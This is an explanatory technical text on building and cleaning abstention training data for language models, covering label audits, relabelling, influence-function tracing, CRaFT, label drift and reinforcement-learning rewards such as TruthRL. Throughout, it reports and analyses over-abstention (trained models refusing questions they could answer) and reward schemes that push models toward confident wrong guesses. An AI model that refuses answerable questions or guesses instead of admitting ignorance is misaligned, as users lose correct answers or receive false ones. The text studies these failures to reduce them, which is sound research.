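Their counts add up to 3,821 flags, or 10.7% of the questions. Seven of the sets account for 77% of the flags but only 42% of the questions. They looked closely at six of these seven, and the table also includes a set with few flags for comparison.

| Set | Flagged | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 32.6% | The prompt demands "A" or "B", while the label demands abstention |
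| Medical cases | 32.5% | Deleting most of the patient's history leaves many questions answerable |
| "Known unknowns" | 17.2% | Open questions that call for a discussion are labelled unanswerable |
| History exams | 16.7% | The answer options give the answer away |
| Invented species | 15.2% | The prompt invites the model to use its biological knowledge, and the label penalises that |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 11.1% | The text still contains the answer |
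| School maths | 0.9% | None reported |

In one of the medical cases, the only history left is "65-year-old female with newly diagnosed breast cancer." The question asks which operation removes the entire breast, and mastectomy is one of the options. The case is labeled as one where the model should abstain.

Most of these faults come from a rule applied to a whole set, so a builder should audit each source and each question template separately, reading at least 20 questions from each. If a fault affects a third of a set, 20 questions from that set will almost certainly include an example of it.

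The flags are weak evidence of labeling errors. Li and colleagues say that a flag doesn't prove a label wrong, and they give an example from each of the six sets but no count of confirmed errors. The four models may also fail on the same questions, since three are built on Qwen3 and all four had the same special training in comparing chains of reasoning. With an ordinary prompt, each abstained on only 50–53% of the questions where the benchmark counts abstention as correct. All four would fail together on 5–6% of those questions if their failures were independent, and on about half if their failures were identical. Some flags may therefore only reflect a shared tendency to answer when the models should abstain.

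Related models can make nearly identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that two closely related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time when both were wrong. When the only choices are answering and abstaining, two wrong models always agree because there is only one wrong choice.

Agreement is more informative when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 exam questions with ten options each. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option that the answer key marked wrong. For six of them, the published answer was wrong or more than one option was right. All 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong, but the published answers to most of those were correct.

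Li and colleagues argue that the bad labels hid differences between training methods. When they rescored five 14-billion-parameter models without the two worst sets, F1 rose by about 5 points for every model, but the ranking stayed the same and the gap between best and worst did not widen. The gap in recall, the share of should-abstain questions that a model declines, widened by about one point, which only weakly supports their argument. Scores would have risen even if the labels were right, because the removed sets were the ones where the models' responses most often contradicted the labels.

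AbstentionBench labels also mark when a model should abstain, not what a particular model knows. The breakdown by source can also be used for knowledge labels, but the votes should be repeated answers from the target model.

### Dropping or relabelling doubtful questions

Repairing a shared cause of errors, such as a bad alias list, comes first because it corrects many labels at once. The table shows how some options for handling the remaining scattered errors would affect the invented dataset of 10,000 questions. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a filter removes 60% of the wrong labels and 20% of the right ones, and that each new round of labelling makes errors at the original rates, independently of earlier rounds.

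| Treatment | False-unknown | False-known | Questions left | Wrong "I don't know" targets | Wrong answer targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 600 | 10,000 | 15% | 10% |
| Drop doubtful questions | 240 | 240 | 7,520 | 8% | 5% |
| Relabel only the "unknown" questions | 60 | 1,110 | 10,000 | 2% | 16% |
| Relabel everything twice, take the majority | 168 | 243 | 10,000 | 4% | 4% |

Relabelling only the "unknown" questions to reduce a trained model's excessive refusals fixes 540 false-unknown labels but creates 510 false-known ones, because the model gets another chance to guess right. Relabelling every question avoids this without discarding any, but it takes more responses and can't remove errors that repeat every time.

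Dropping doubtful labels takes less work if the builder already has a measure of doubt, such as a probe's distance from its boundary. But it discards correct labels along with wrong ones, and some of the correct ones may be the most useful. Zhu and colleagues keep only the "unknown" questions on which the model's responses vary most. This discards questions on which the model keeps repeating one wrong answer, where a user most needs it to abstain.

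A filter can also lower the error rate without recognising errors. *AutoRefine* (2026) flipped a quarter of the labels for some computer code, then tested a filter on them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 set aside labels it doubted, and the error rate fell from 25.2% to 14.0%. But it set aside most "failure" labels, whether they were wrong (19 of 21) or right (20 of 27), so dropping every "failure" label would have worked as well. It kept 10 of the 11 failures falsely labelled as successes. In a second test, where defects were often visible in the code, the filter set aside a larger share of the flipped labels than of the correct ones, but the error rate fell only from 24.9% to 20.4%.

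A builder can run the same test by flipping some labels in a copy of the dataset and counting what the filter removes from each class. The balance between the classes also affects the trained model's behaviour. When An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 questions but raised the share whose target was an answer, the trained models gave more right and more wrong answers. A filter that mainly removes "unknown" labels will have the same effect, so the builder should restore the original balance before attributing a change in behaviour to cleaner labels.

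How many questions a builder should drop depends on how many they can spare. For a separate pool of 38,272 maths problems, Li and colleagues had a model judge each problem four times and dropped it if any judgment rejected it, which removed 11.7% of the pool. They reasoned that a bad problem can spoil many training examples, while losing a good one only makes a large pool smaller by one. That argument is weaker for a builder who has only a few hundred "unknown" questions.

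### Weighting

Weighting keeps every question but trains the model less on those with doubtful labels. This loses some of the signal from correct labels on hard questions, and wrong labels still train the model toward the wrong behavior, though less strongly.

The weights have to be lower where the label is more doubtful, which isn't always where the model is less accurate. Knowledge-weighted fine-tuning gives its lowest weight to questions that the model got wrong five times out of five, although "unknown" is a fairly safe label for those. With a threshold of 0.5, a weight of |2p̂ − 1|, where p̂ is the share of correct responses, would match the label's reliability more closely. For ten responses, the weight is 1 if none or all are correct, 0.4 if seven are, and 0 if five are.

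### Tracing abstention to individual examples

The remaining option starts from the trained model's behaviour and looks for the examples that shaped it. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this with influence functions, which estimate how a slight increase in one example's weight would change some chosen quantity f. For a training example z and model weights θ, the influence is

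I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where L is the loss on the example and H is a matrix describing the curvature of the total training loss. They took f to be the average log-probability of short refusals to 300 questions that a model should decline. They then ranked 64,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and selected 1,600 from each end. The "helpful" end should raise abstention and the "harmful" end should lower it.

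Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Replacing their responses with refusals worked much better. These are the results for OLMo2-7B, the largest of the four models tested. "Precision" is the share of the model's refusals that were right.

| Responses replaced with refusals | Recall | Precision | Correct decisions to answer or abstain |
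|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 77.0% | 70.1% |
| Random examples | 50.2% | 72.7% | 69.5% |
| "Helpful" examples | 59.7% | 70.7% | 70.2% |
| "Harmful" examples | 63.3% | 67.7% | 70.0% |

The share of correct decisions didn't change, so the model added about as many wrong refusals as right ones, though Luo and colleagues describe the extra over-refusal as minor. The ranking found examples that are effective for changing how often the model abstains, but those examples aren't necessarily mislabeled.

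One "harmful" example asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the training response describes both in vague terms. That could well be a false-known label for a small model. But the researchers replaced such responses without testing what the model knew, so the method also discards good answers. For a knowledge dataset, it would be safer to use the ranking to decide which labels to check first, and to change only those that fail. Most of the gains came on the kinds of question used for the ranking, so the 300 target questions should be ones the target model doesn't know.

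Influence scores take a lot of compute to calculate for large models. A ranking made with a 1-billion-parameter model generally still beat random selection on the other three models, so a small model can narrow the search, though the target model still has to answer the questions.

### Circular evaluation

After cleaning the labels, a builder can test whether the trained model improved. The result can be misleading if the builder labeled the test questions the same way as the training questions.

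Suppose the test set has the same 1,200 errors per 10,000 questions as the invented dataset, all on recognisable kinds of question, such as those about scientists' fields. A model with perfect judgement answers the 6,000 questions it knows, declines the other 4,000, and agrees with 88% of the labels. A model that has learned the recipe's mistakes withholds 600 answers it knows, guesses on 600 questions it doesn't, and agrees with 100% of the labels. Random errors favour the second model less, because it can't predict them on new questions.

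Both An and colleagues and *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* create their test labels with the same method that R-Tuning uses for its training labels. An and colleagues' scoring table has no cell for questions that the initial model failed and the trained model answers correctly, so the trained model gets no credit for that improvement.

The shares of correct, wrong and abstained responses are better to report because they need no knowledge label. An and colleagues give the correct and wrong shares for their test with a retrieved passage that contains the answer. The last two columns below show the score used earlier to choose a threshold, correct − c × wrong.

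| Method | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Combined score | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0% | not given | 42.4 | −15.2 |
| Probe labels without filter | 67.3% | 13.0% | 19.7% | 61.0 | 54.3 | 28.3 |
| GeoDe, before-answer version | 51.5% | 9.2% | 39.3% | 61.8 | 42.3 | 23.9 |

GeoDe has the higher combined score, but per 100 questions it gives about 16 fewer correct answers and only 4 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice only if c is above about 4. At c = 1, it does no better than the model before fine-tuning.

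The three rates don't show how many of the abstentions were unnecessary. The builder can estimate this by asking the untrained model each declined question ten times and averaging its accuracy. If the trained model declines 2,000 questions and the untrained model is right on them 30% of the time, training has removed about 600 correct answers. This estimate needs no threshold, but it needs sound reference answers and a reliable grader, so the audit should cover the test questions too.

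## How fine-tuning changes what the labels describe

A knowledge label describes the target model at the moment the builder questioned it. Fine-tuning then changes the model, so a label that passed the audit can be wrong before training ends. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in three of ten responses, and the builder labels the question unknown using a threshold of 0.5. A few hundred training steps later, the model might answer correctly in seven of ten, while the training target is still "I don't know".

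Training can change a model's answers in four ways.

| What training does | Does it change the model's knowledge? | Label that becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Brings out a stored fact that the model used to miss | No, only its recall | "Unknown" |
| Adds a fact the model never had | Yes | "Unknown" |
| Damages a fact the model had | Yes, unless the fact is still stored but harder to recall | "Known" |
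| Makes the model more or less ready to answer | No | Neither |

Better recall makes an "unknown" label false only if "known" means that the model reliably produces the answer, which is the definition that suits abstention fine-tuning. A change in how readily the model answers makes no label false, but builders can easily mistake it for one of the other changes, because a model that declines a question gives the same reply whether it has lost the answer or has only become less ready to give it.

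### Learning new facts harms old ones

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on training sets of a fixed size, varying the share of questions from SliCK's Unknown category. Every question kept its reference answer as the target, so the model had to learn facts it lacked. They tested the model when its accuracy on separate development questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when it could reproduce every training answer.

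The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer the known questions. At the early stopping point it had picked up few of them, and removing them from the training set hardly changed the results. After 50 passes they had done clear harm. A simple formula fitted test accuracy well across all the runs (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U.

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown examples. If half the training questions are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Learning the unknown half as well lowers the predicted score to 36.4%. Learning unknown examples also reduced accuracy on seven kinds of question that weren't in the training data, though the effect was smaller (the coefficient for U was −3.0).

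The next table shows which labels stayed true. It gives the percentage of test questions that the trained models answered correctly. None of these questions appeared in training.

| Training questions | Stopping point | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | Early | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 |
| MaybeKnown only | Early | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 |
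| Unknown only | Early | 95.6 | 52.9 | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| Unknown only | 50 passes | 55.8 | 36.6 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The strict "unknown" labels hardly changed, and the HighlyKnown labels stayed accurate as long as training stopped early. The two middle categories depended much more on the training data. Training on MaybeKnown questions instead of HighlyKnown ones raised accuracy on other MaybeKnown questions by almost 10 points. Since the training data didn't contain those answers, the model must have become better at recalling facts it already had. Labels close to the knowledge threshold are therefore the most likely to become outdated during a short training run.

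Abstention fine-tuning avoids much of the harm because it trains the model to refuse unknown questions instead of teaching it new facts. Gekhman and colleagues tested this on a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model. When the targets were the reference answers, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes through the data. When the target for the unknown half was "I don't know", the model was correct on 61.8% of the questions it answered, both at early stopping and after 50 passes. But it answered slightly fewer questions after 50 passes, so its correct answers fell from about 36.3% of all questions to 34.4%.

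An abstention dataset can still contain facts that are new to the model. This happens when a question is wrongly labeled as known and the builder trains on its reference answer. It also happens in the main version of R-Tuning, which keeps the reference answer for every unknown question.

### Forgetting facts and learning to guess

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a habit of giving answers it couldn't support, as Schulman had argued. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes the damage to forgetting. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know, then tested it on other questions it had known well. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When they left out the unknown questions, accuracy stayed stable and ended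 at 95.8%.

To find the cause, they taught the model which countries some invented places were in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". After the model learned a million of these facts, its accuracy on real places was 39 points lower with the realistic names, but at most 4 points lower with the codes. Mixing pieces of code into the names gave results in between. With 10,000 new facts, the drop in accuracy grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's internal representations of the invented places became more like those of real cities.

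Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a set of pairs, each linking a subject's representation k to an answer. When the model learns a fact about a new subject j, its scores for the possible answers about an old subject h shift by

(push towards the new answer) × ⟨kⱼ, kₕ⟩,

where the second factor measures how much the two representations overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece too. With many new facts, the risk of forgetting subject h grows with the sum of the squared overlaps, and it is higher if the right answer was only narrowly ahead to begin with. The account is meant to predict which facts suffer most, not by how much. It gives another reason to expect unstable labels near the threshold.

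These experiments are good evidence that similar facts interfere with each other, but they don't rule out Schulman's explanation. The model can distinguish a random code from a name, so it might learn to guess only about codes. More importantly, the experiments tested only questions the model had known well, so they don't show how training changed its replies to questions it didn't know, which is where Schulman expected it to start guessing.

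Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at those replies directly. Their idea was that a model can't easily learn the right answer to each unfamiliar training question, so it learns whatever general reply does best on all of them. If L is the training loss and sᵢ is the target for question i, this "blind guess" is the distribution P that minimises

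Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar training questions.

They tested this by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on four-option MMLU questions. The correct answers were spread evenly over A to D for the familiar questions, but were half B and half C for the unfamiliar ones. On familiar test questions, the fine-tuned model tended to predict the correct letter. As the test questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C.

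Kang and colleagues made three versions of a TriviaQA training set. The model trained on reference answers throughout gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions increasingly declined instead. The third version had just as many "I don't know" targets, but assigned them regardless of familiarity, and the trained model's refusals didn't vary with familiarity either. This is some of the clearest evidence that which training questions are labeled "I don't know" determines when a model learns to abstain. Becker and colleagues found a related effect in long answers when they varied the share of known claims.

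The two explanations are compatible. Interference can damage facts the model knew, while the training targets on unfamiliar questions determine what it does when it has no answer. Both matter for a stale label. If training brings out the answer to a question but the target is still a refusal, the model is trained to refuse a question it can answer, and it learns a less clear rule for when to refuse.

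Kaplan and colleagues also tested two ways to limit forgetting. One was to update only the model's attention layers, which let it learn the question format but almost none of the new facts. The other was self-distillation, in which they trained the model on known questions for one pass, saved a copy, and then continued training with a penalty for moving the model's output probabilities away from the copy's. The model still learned nearly all the new facts, and accuracy on the old ones fell by only about 2 points from its peak.

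The damage was smaller with 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, which contained facts only incidentally. Accuracy on separate factual questions was 82.0% before training and ended at 79.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training. Kaplan and colleagues emphasise the 7.4-point fall from the peak during ordinary fine-tuning. For labels made before training, the change from the starting point matters more, and that was a loss of about 2.6 points. This is a net figure, so the share of questions that changed between right and wrong could be larger.

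### When only the readiness to answer changes

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to admit ignorance without harming its ability to recognise what it doesn't know. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did much worse on a test of honesty after fine-tuning on HotpotQA. But probes trained on the original model's activations could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions when applied to the fine-tuned model. Its honesty score also recovered substantially after just 60 steps of abstention training.

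This supports a change in behaviour, but less strongly than it appears to. The unanswerable questions had false premises, so the probes may have detected something odd in the question instead of a missing fact. The recovery may also have come mostly from refusing more often. In Shi and colleagues' main comparison, abstention training raised F1 on these questions from 56.5 to 68.6, but the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23.3 to 20.9 points. Another method scored 67.1 with a gap of only 2.3 points, so it refused both kinds of question almost equally often.

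*SEAT* (2025) also describes models that admit ignorance before they are fine-tuned on unrelated facts but make up answers afterwards. Its analysis suggests that fine-tuning can displace the internal representations associated with abstention, so the change may go deeper than Shi and colleagues believe.

A change of prompt can make the effects of training even harder to separate. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B answered 66.8% of TriviaQA questions correctly before training and 55.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on reference answers. The drop may not all be lost knowledge, because their description of the prompts implies that only the test after fine-tuning invited the model to say "I don't know".

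| Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, plain prompt | 66.8% | 33.2% | 0% |
| Before training, with the invitation | 53.9% | 20.8% | 25.3% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning, with the invitation | 55.0% | 38.1% | 6.9% |

With the same prompt, training barely changed the number of correct answers but nearly doubled the number of wrong ones, so much of its effect was on how readily the model answered. Training may still have done some real damage, because the model declined only 6.9% of the questions afterward, too few to explain the whole 11.8-point fall from the plain prompt.

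### CRaFT step by step

Zhu and colleagues designed CRaFT to find labels that training is likely to make false. They attribute over-abstention to two kinds of conflict in the training data. A static conflict occurs when questions with similar internal representations have opposite labels. They measure these conflicts by pairing each "unknown" question with the most similar "known" one and calculating the share of pairs whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold such as 0.97. A dynamic conflict occurs when the model becomes able to answer a question during training, but the target response is still a refusal.

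1. Ask the target model every question and record its accuracy and certainty. For open questions, accuracy is the share of ten responses that are right, and certainty is the average similarity between the responses. For multiple choice, accuracy is the probability of the correct option, and certainty depends on how concentrated the probabilities are.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly almost every time. This trial run shows how training changes the model's answers without teaching it new facts.
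3. Ask the copy all the questions again, and calculate Δ = accuracy after − accuracy before. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts certainty from accuracy, but the later steps need the change in accuracy.)
4. Divide the questions into known and unknown by their original accuracy. Keep an "unknown" question only if Δ is negative.
5. From what remains, choose the "known" questions with the highest certainty and the "unknown" ones with the lowest. Zhu and colleagues used four "unknown" questions for every "known" one.
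6. Fine-tune the original model on the selected questions, with "I don't know" as the target for the unknown ones.

Step 4 wrongly discards the open questions that the model most clearly doesn't know. If the original model got a question wrong ten times out of ten, its accuracy on that question can't fall any further, so the rule removes it. A caption in the paper describes a milder rule that removes only questions whose accuracy rises, which is the better choice for builders.

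Step 5 has the drawback noted earlier, that it tends to leave the model's confident errors out of the abstention data.

The main evidence for dynamic conflict comes from the trial run. Llama 3 8B began with an accuracy below 0.5 on 5,175 MMLU questions, and it improved on 3,571 (69%) of them. A rise in the correct option's probability from 0.05 to 0.10 counts as an improvement, even though the model would still usually be wrong, so it did not necessarily learn to answer all 3,571.

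The trial may also have made the model's predictions less extreme. Among the 8,867 questions with an accuracy of 0.5 or more, only 13% improved, although those close to 1 had little room to rise. On TriviaQA, where an improvement meant at least one more correct response out of ten, 12% of the questions below 0.5 improved. Some of those would have improved by chance if Zhu and colleagues had asked the original model again. The trial shows that accuracies change, but not how many labels become false.

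### Does CRaFT reduce over-abstention?

Zhu and colleagues say it does. They compared CRaFT with a simple method that chooses labels by accuracy alone, and with two partial versions of CRaFT. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B as percentages of all test questions. "Declined" is the percentage left after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Method | MMLU correct | MMLU wrong | MMLU declined | TriviaQA correct | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined |
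|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recipe | 63.9 | 21.6 | 14.5 | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 |
| Trial run only | 62.1 | 18.4 | 19.5 | 43.0 | 11.2 | 45.8 |
| Certainty only | 57.5 | 15.3 | 27.2 | 49.1 | 18.0 | 32.9 |
| CRaFT | 53.3 | 9.6 | 37.1 | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 |

CRaFT abstained more than the simple recipe on both datasets. On MMLU, it declined an extra 22.6% of the questions, which reduced correct answers by 10.6 points and wrong answers by 12.0 points. Across two models and four datasets, it gave fewer correct answers in seven of eight comparisons.

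The version that uses only the trial run is the most direct test of dynamic conflict. If refusals on improving questions cause over-abstention, removing them should bring back correct answers. Instead, this version gave fewer correct answers than the simple recipe in all eight comparisons. This may be because Zhu and colleagues kept the ratio of refusals to answers the same, replacing each question they removed with another refusal. The experiment therefore doesn't test removing the improving questions and training on fewer refusals.

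Selecting by certainty reduced abstention on TriviaQA but also produced more wrong answers. For Llama 3 8B, correct answers rose by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 4.8.

CRaFT's advantage appears in the Truthful Helpfulness Score, a measure that Zhu and colleagues introduced. Although they define it by the area of a triangle, it simplifies to

score = correct − (C₀/W₀) × wrong,

where C₀ and W₀ are the shares of correct and wrong answers before training. This is the score used earlier to choose a knowledge threshold, with the cost of a wrong answer, c, set to C₀/W₀. For Llama 3 8B on MMLU, c is about 2, and CRaFT scores 34.0 against 20.4 for the simple recipe. But the model's original accuracy is an odd basis for this cost. On Natural Questions, where the same model was wrong more often, the formula sets c at only about 0.7.

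A builder can choose c directly instead. CRaFT makes fewer errors than the simple recipe but abstains more, so it is better on MMLU if c is above about 0.9, and on TriviaQA if c is above about 0.8. Many builders of an honest model would set c higher than that, so CRaFT may well be worth using.

### Keeping the labels up to date

The safest way to avoid stale labels is to do less training between labelling and release. A builder could combine that with a trial run and regular checks, using the steps below. Zhu and colleagues re-ask the questions after their trial run, but none of the studies described here makes new labels between rounds of the main training, so step 4 is a proposal that has not been tested directly.

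1. **Label the checkpoint closest to the final model.** Finish any training on instructions or specialist subjects first, and leave abstention fine-tuning until last. Labels made on the base model would miss the effects of everything in between.
2. **Run a trial.** Fine-tune a copy on about 1,000 well-known questions, using the planned learning rate and prompt. Then ask it the questions again, starting with those near the threshold. Change a label only if the new accuracy is clearly on the other side, and leave the question out if the result is unclear. Another option is to continue training from the trial copy and take all the labels from it.
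3. **Train in short rounds.** Stop when accuracy on separate questions peaks. Long training gives the model time to memorise any new facts that false-known labels have let in.
4. **Make new labels between rounds.** Ask the current model again, but with a prompt that requires an answer. Otherwise a false-unknown label can become permanent, because the model learns to refuse the question, and the next round of labelling counts the refusals as ignorance. If the model still refuses, use the copy from the trial run.
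5. **Measure the drift on questions outside the training data.** Use the same grader and the same answer-requiring prompt before and after training.

Reinforcement learning can do something like step 4 continuously, because it scores the current model's own responses.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, measured drift by sorting 21,036 questions into three categories of knowledge for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the model on new facts, and sorting the same questions again. They trained it with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices and leaves the original weights alone. After training on ten new facts, questions moved to a lower category at a rate of 0.245 and to a higher one at a rate of 0.021. With fifty new facts, the rates were 0.148 and 0.060, so the amount of new data is evidently a poor guide to how many labels will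 change. Adding ten well-known questions for each of the ten new facts reduced the downward rate from 0.245 to 0.158.

Some labels will change even without fine-tuning, because the model's responses vary. The builder should therefore run the labeling procedure twice before fine-tuning, and subtract the number of labels that differ between those runs from the number that change after fine-tuning. The figures below are invented.

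| Labels that change | Known before (600) | Unknown before (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Second labelling of the untrained model | 20 | 20 |
| Labelling after training | 72 | 44 |
| Difference | 52 (8.7%) | 24 (6%) |

The 52 questions are about facts that training has damaged or made harder to recall. The 24 are probably about facts the model had already stored and training made easier to recall, since the training data didn't contain these questions. If the audit found that 10% of the "known" labels were wrong to begin with, having another 8.7% become wrong is a good reason to make new labels.

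The builder should then ask the same questions with the product's normal prompt. Suppose the trained model declines 90 of the 600 known questions, but answers 60 of those 90 correctly when required to answer. For those 60, training has changed only how readily the model answers. Their original "known" labels are still right, and the next round of training should keep answers as the targets for these questions.

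## Reinforcement learning rewards instead of fixed labels

Labels lag behind the model as it trains, even when they are remade between rounds, but reinforcement learning can remove this delay. The current model attempts each question several times, a grader marks each attempt as correct, wrong or an abstention, and training raises the probability of the attempts with the highest rewards. Each question has a reference answer but no label. Whether abstaining gets a higher average reward than answering depends on how often the model gets that question right at that point in training.

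### One question, eight attempts

Most of the methods below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It samples a group of responses to one question and gives each response an advantage:

A = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

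Suppose the model answers the Han Solo question eight times. It says "Solo" twice, names a wrong film four times and says "I don't know" twice. The table compares two ways of scoring these attempts.

| Response | Attempts | Reward with a penalty | Advantage | Reward for correctness only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Solo" | 2 | +1 | +1.51 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Wrong film | 4 | −1 | −0.90 | 0 | −0.58 |
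| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | +0.30 | 0 | −0.58 |

With the penalty, the rewards add up to −2 and average −0.25. An abstention scores above that average, so training makes abstaining more likely. With correctness-only rewards, the average is +0.25, and an abstention scores as low as a wrong film.

Correctness-only rewards favour guessing over abstaining in this example. A model that is unsure of the answer can control whether it tries but not whether it is right, so what it learns depends on the average result of trying. The six attempts that name a film have an average advantage of +0.19, against −0.58 for abstaining. With the penalty, those attempts average −0.10 and the abstentions +0.30, so training favours abstaining.

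*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a general argument from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025). If only accuracy is rewarded, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected reward of p and an abstention gets zero, so guessing is better whenever p is above zero.

With rewards of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, abstaining has a positive advantage exactly when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones. If the model later says "Solo" five times, names a wrong film once and abstains twice, the average reward is +0.5, and training discourages the abstentions without anyone having to change a label. If the penalty for a wrong answer is c instead of 1, training starts to discourage abstaining when accuracy rises above c/(1 + c), the same threshold as for labels.

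### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used these three rewards to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets. The table gives average percentages over the four sets when the models had no retrieved documents.

| Method | Llama correct | Llama wrong | Llama declined | Qwen correct | Qwen wrong | Qwen declined |
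|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 |
| Supervised, reference answers only | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 | 21.3 | 78.7 | 0 |
| Supervised, stored knowledge labels | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 |
| Reward of −1 for wrong answers and abstentions | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 |

TruthRL removed about three-fifths of Llama's wrong answers at a cost of roughly one correct answer per 100 questions. Qwen lost about four correct answers per 100 and gave 48 fewer wrong ones. Scoring abstentions the same as wrong answers nearly eliminated them, as the eight-attempt example predicts. (It makes no difference that this version uses −1 where the example used 0, because GRPO's rescaling cancels the change.)

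The main score in *TruthRL* is correct answers minus wrong ones, so a model that refuses every question scores zero. TruthRL is the only method in the table whose average score is above zero, with 10.5 for Llama and 5.7 for Qwen. But both models scored below zero on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, and so did Qwen on Natural Questions.

The reward can also improve the answers. When Llama was given retrieved documents for the CRAG questions, training with the reward raised its correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut its wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%.

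Wei and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining in that setting. The second column is derived from the rewards, and the correct answers are derived from the published score.

| Reward for abstaining | Accuracy above which answering pays | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

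The models' caution changed in the direction expected from the arithmetic, so the reward does control it. Wei and colleagues conclude that zero is the best reward for an abstention, but they score a wrong answer as being as bad as a correct one is good. The model trained with +0.5 gave 6.1 fewer correct answers and 3.6 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than the model trained with zero, so it is the better model if a wrong answer is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a correct one is good.

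### Bringing the labels back

One variant of TruthRL adds stored labels. Wei and colleagues sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question unknown if none of the responses was correct. On unknown questions, abstaining earned a reward of +1 and any other response earned −1. Rewards on the other questions stayed the same.

The labels helped the version that scored abstentions as wrong answers, raising its average score with retrieval from 4.5 to 11.7, but the standard version's score fell from 25.6 to 23.2. Wei and colleagues suggest that stored labels don't update as the model's knowledge changes. GRPO's formula suggests the same weakness. When a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, raising the abstention reward from 0 to +1 leaves every advantage unchanged. The label has an effect only when the model now answers an "unknown" question correctly, and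 in that case it penalizes the correct answer.

An older method keeps the labels inside a reward model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Rejection Improves Reliability*, call it reinforcement learning from knowledge feedback (RLKF):

1. Sample several responses to each question from the target model, Llama-2-7b-chat.
2. Turn them into a preference pair. If all are correct, the pair prefers a correct answer to a refusal. If some are correct, it prefers a correct answer to a wrong one. If none are, it prefers a refusal to a wrong answer.
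3. For questions without reference answers, prefer an answer if more than half of the responses agree, and a refusal if fewer than half do.
4. Train a reward model on general helpfulness data and then on these pairs.
5. Train the language model with PPO against this reward model.

The pairs describe the model before training, so RLKF still depends on fixed labels. Even so, it worked well on TriviaQA. Compared with the untrained model without a system prompt, correct answers fell from 58.9% to 50.1% and wrong answers from 38.8% to 18.1%.

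Xu and colleagues also tried direct rewards of +1, 0 and −1, well before TruthRL, but they helped little. On arithmetic questions, the untrained model with a cautious system prompt gave 24.1% correct and 31.0% wrong answers. Training with direct rewards gave 27.6% correct and 32.4% wrong, while RLKF gave 31.9% and 11.9%. In *TruthRL*, direct rewards did better than RLKF. Llama without retrieval scored +10.5 with direct rewards and −9.8 with RLKF.

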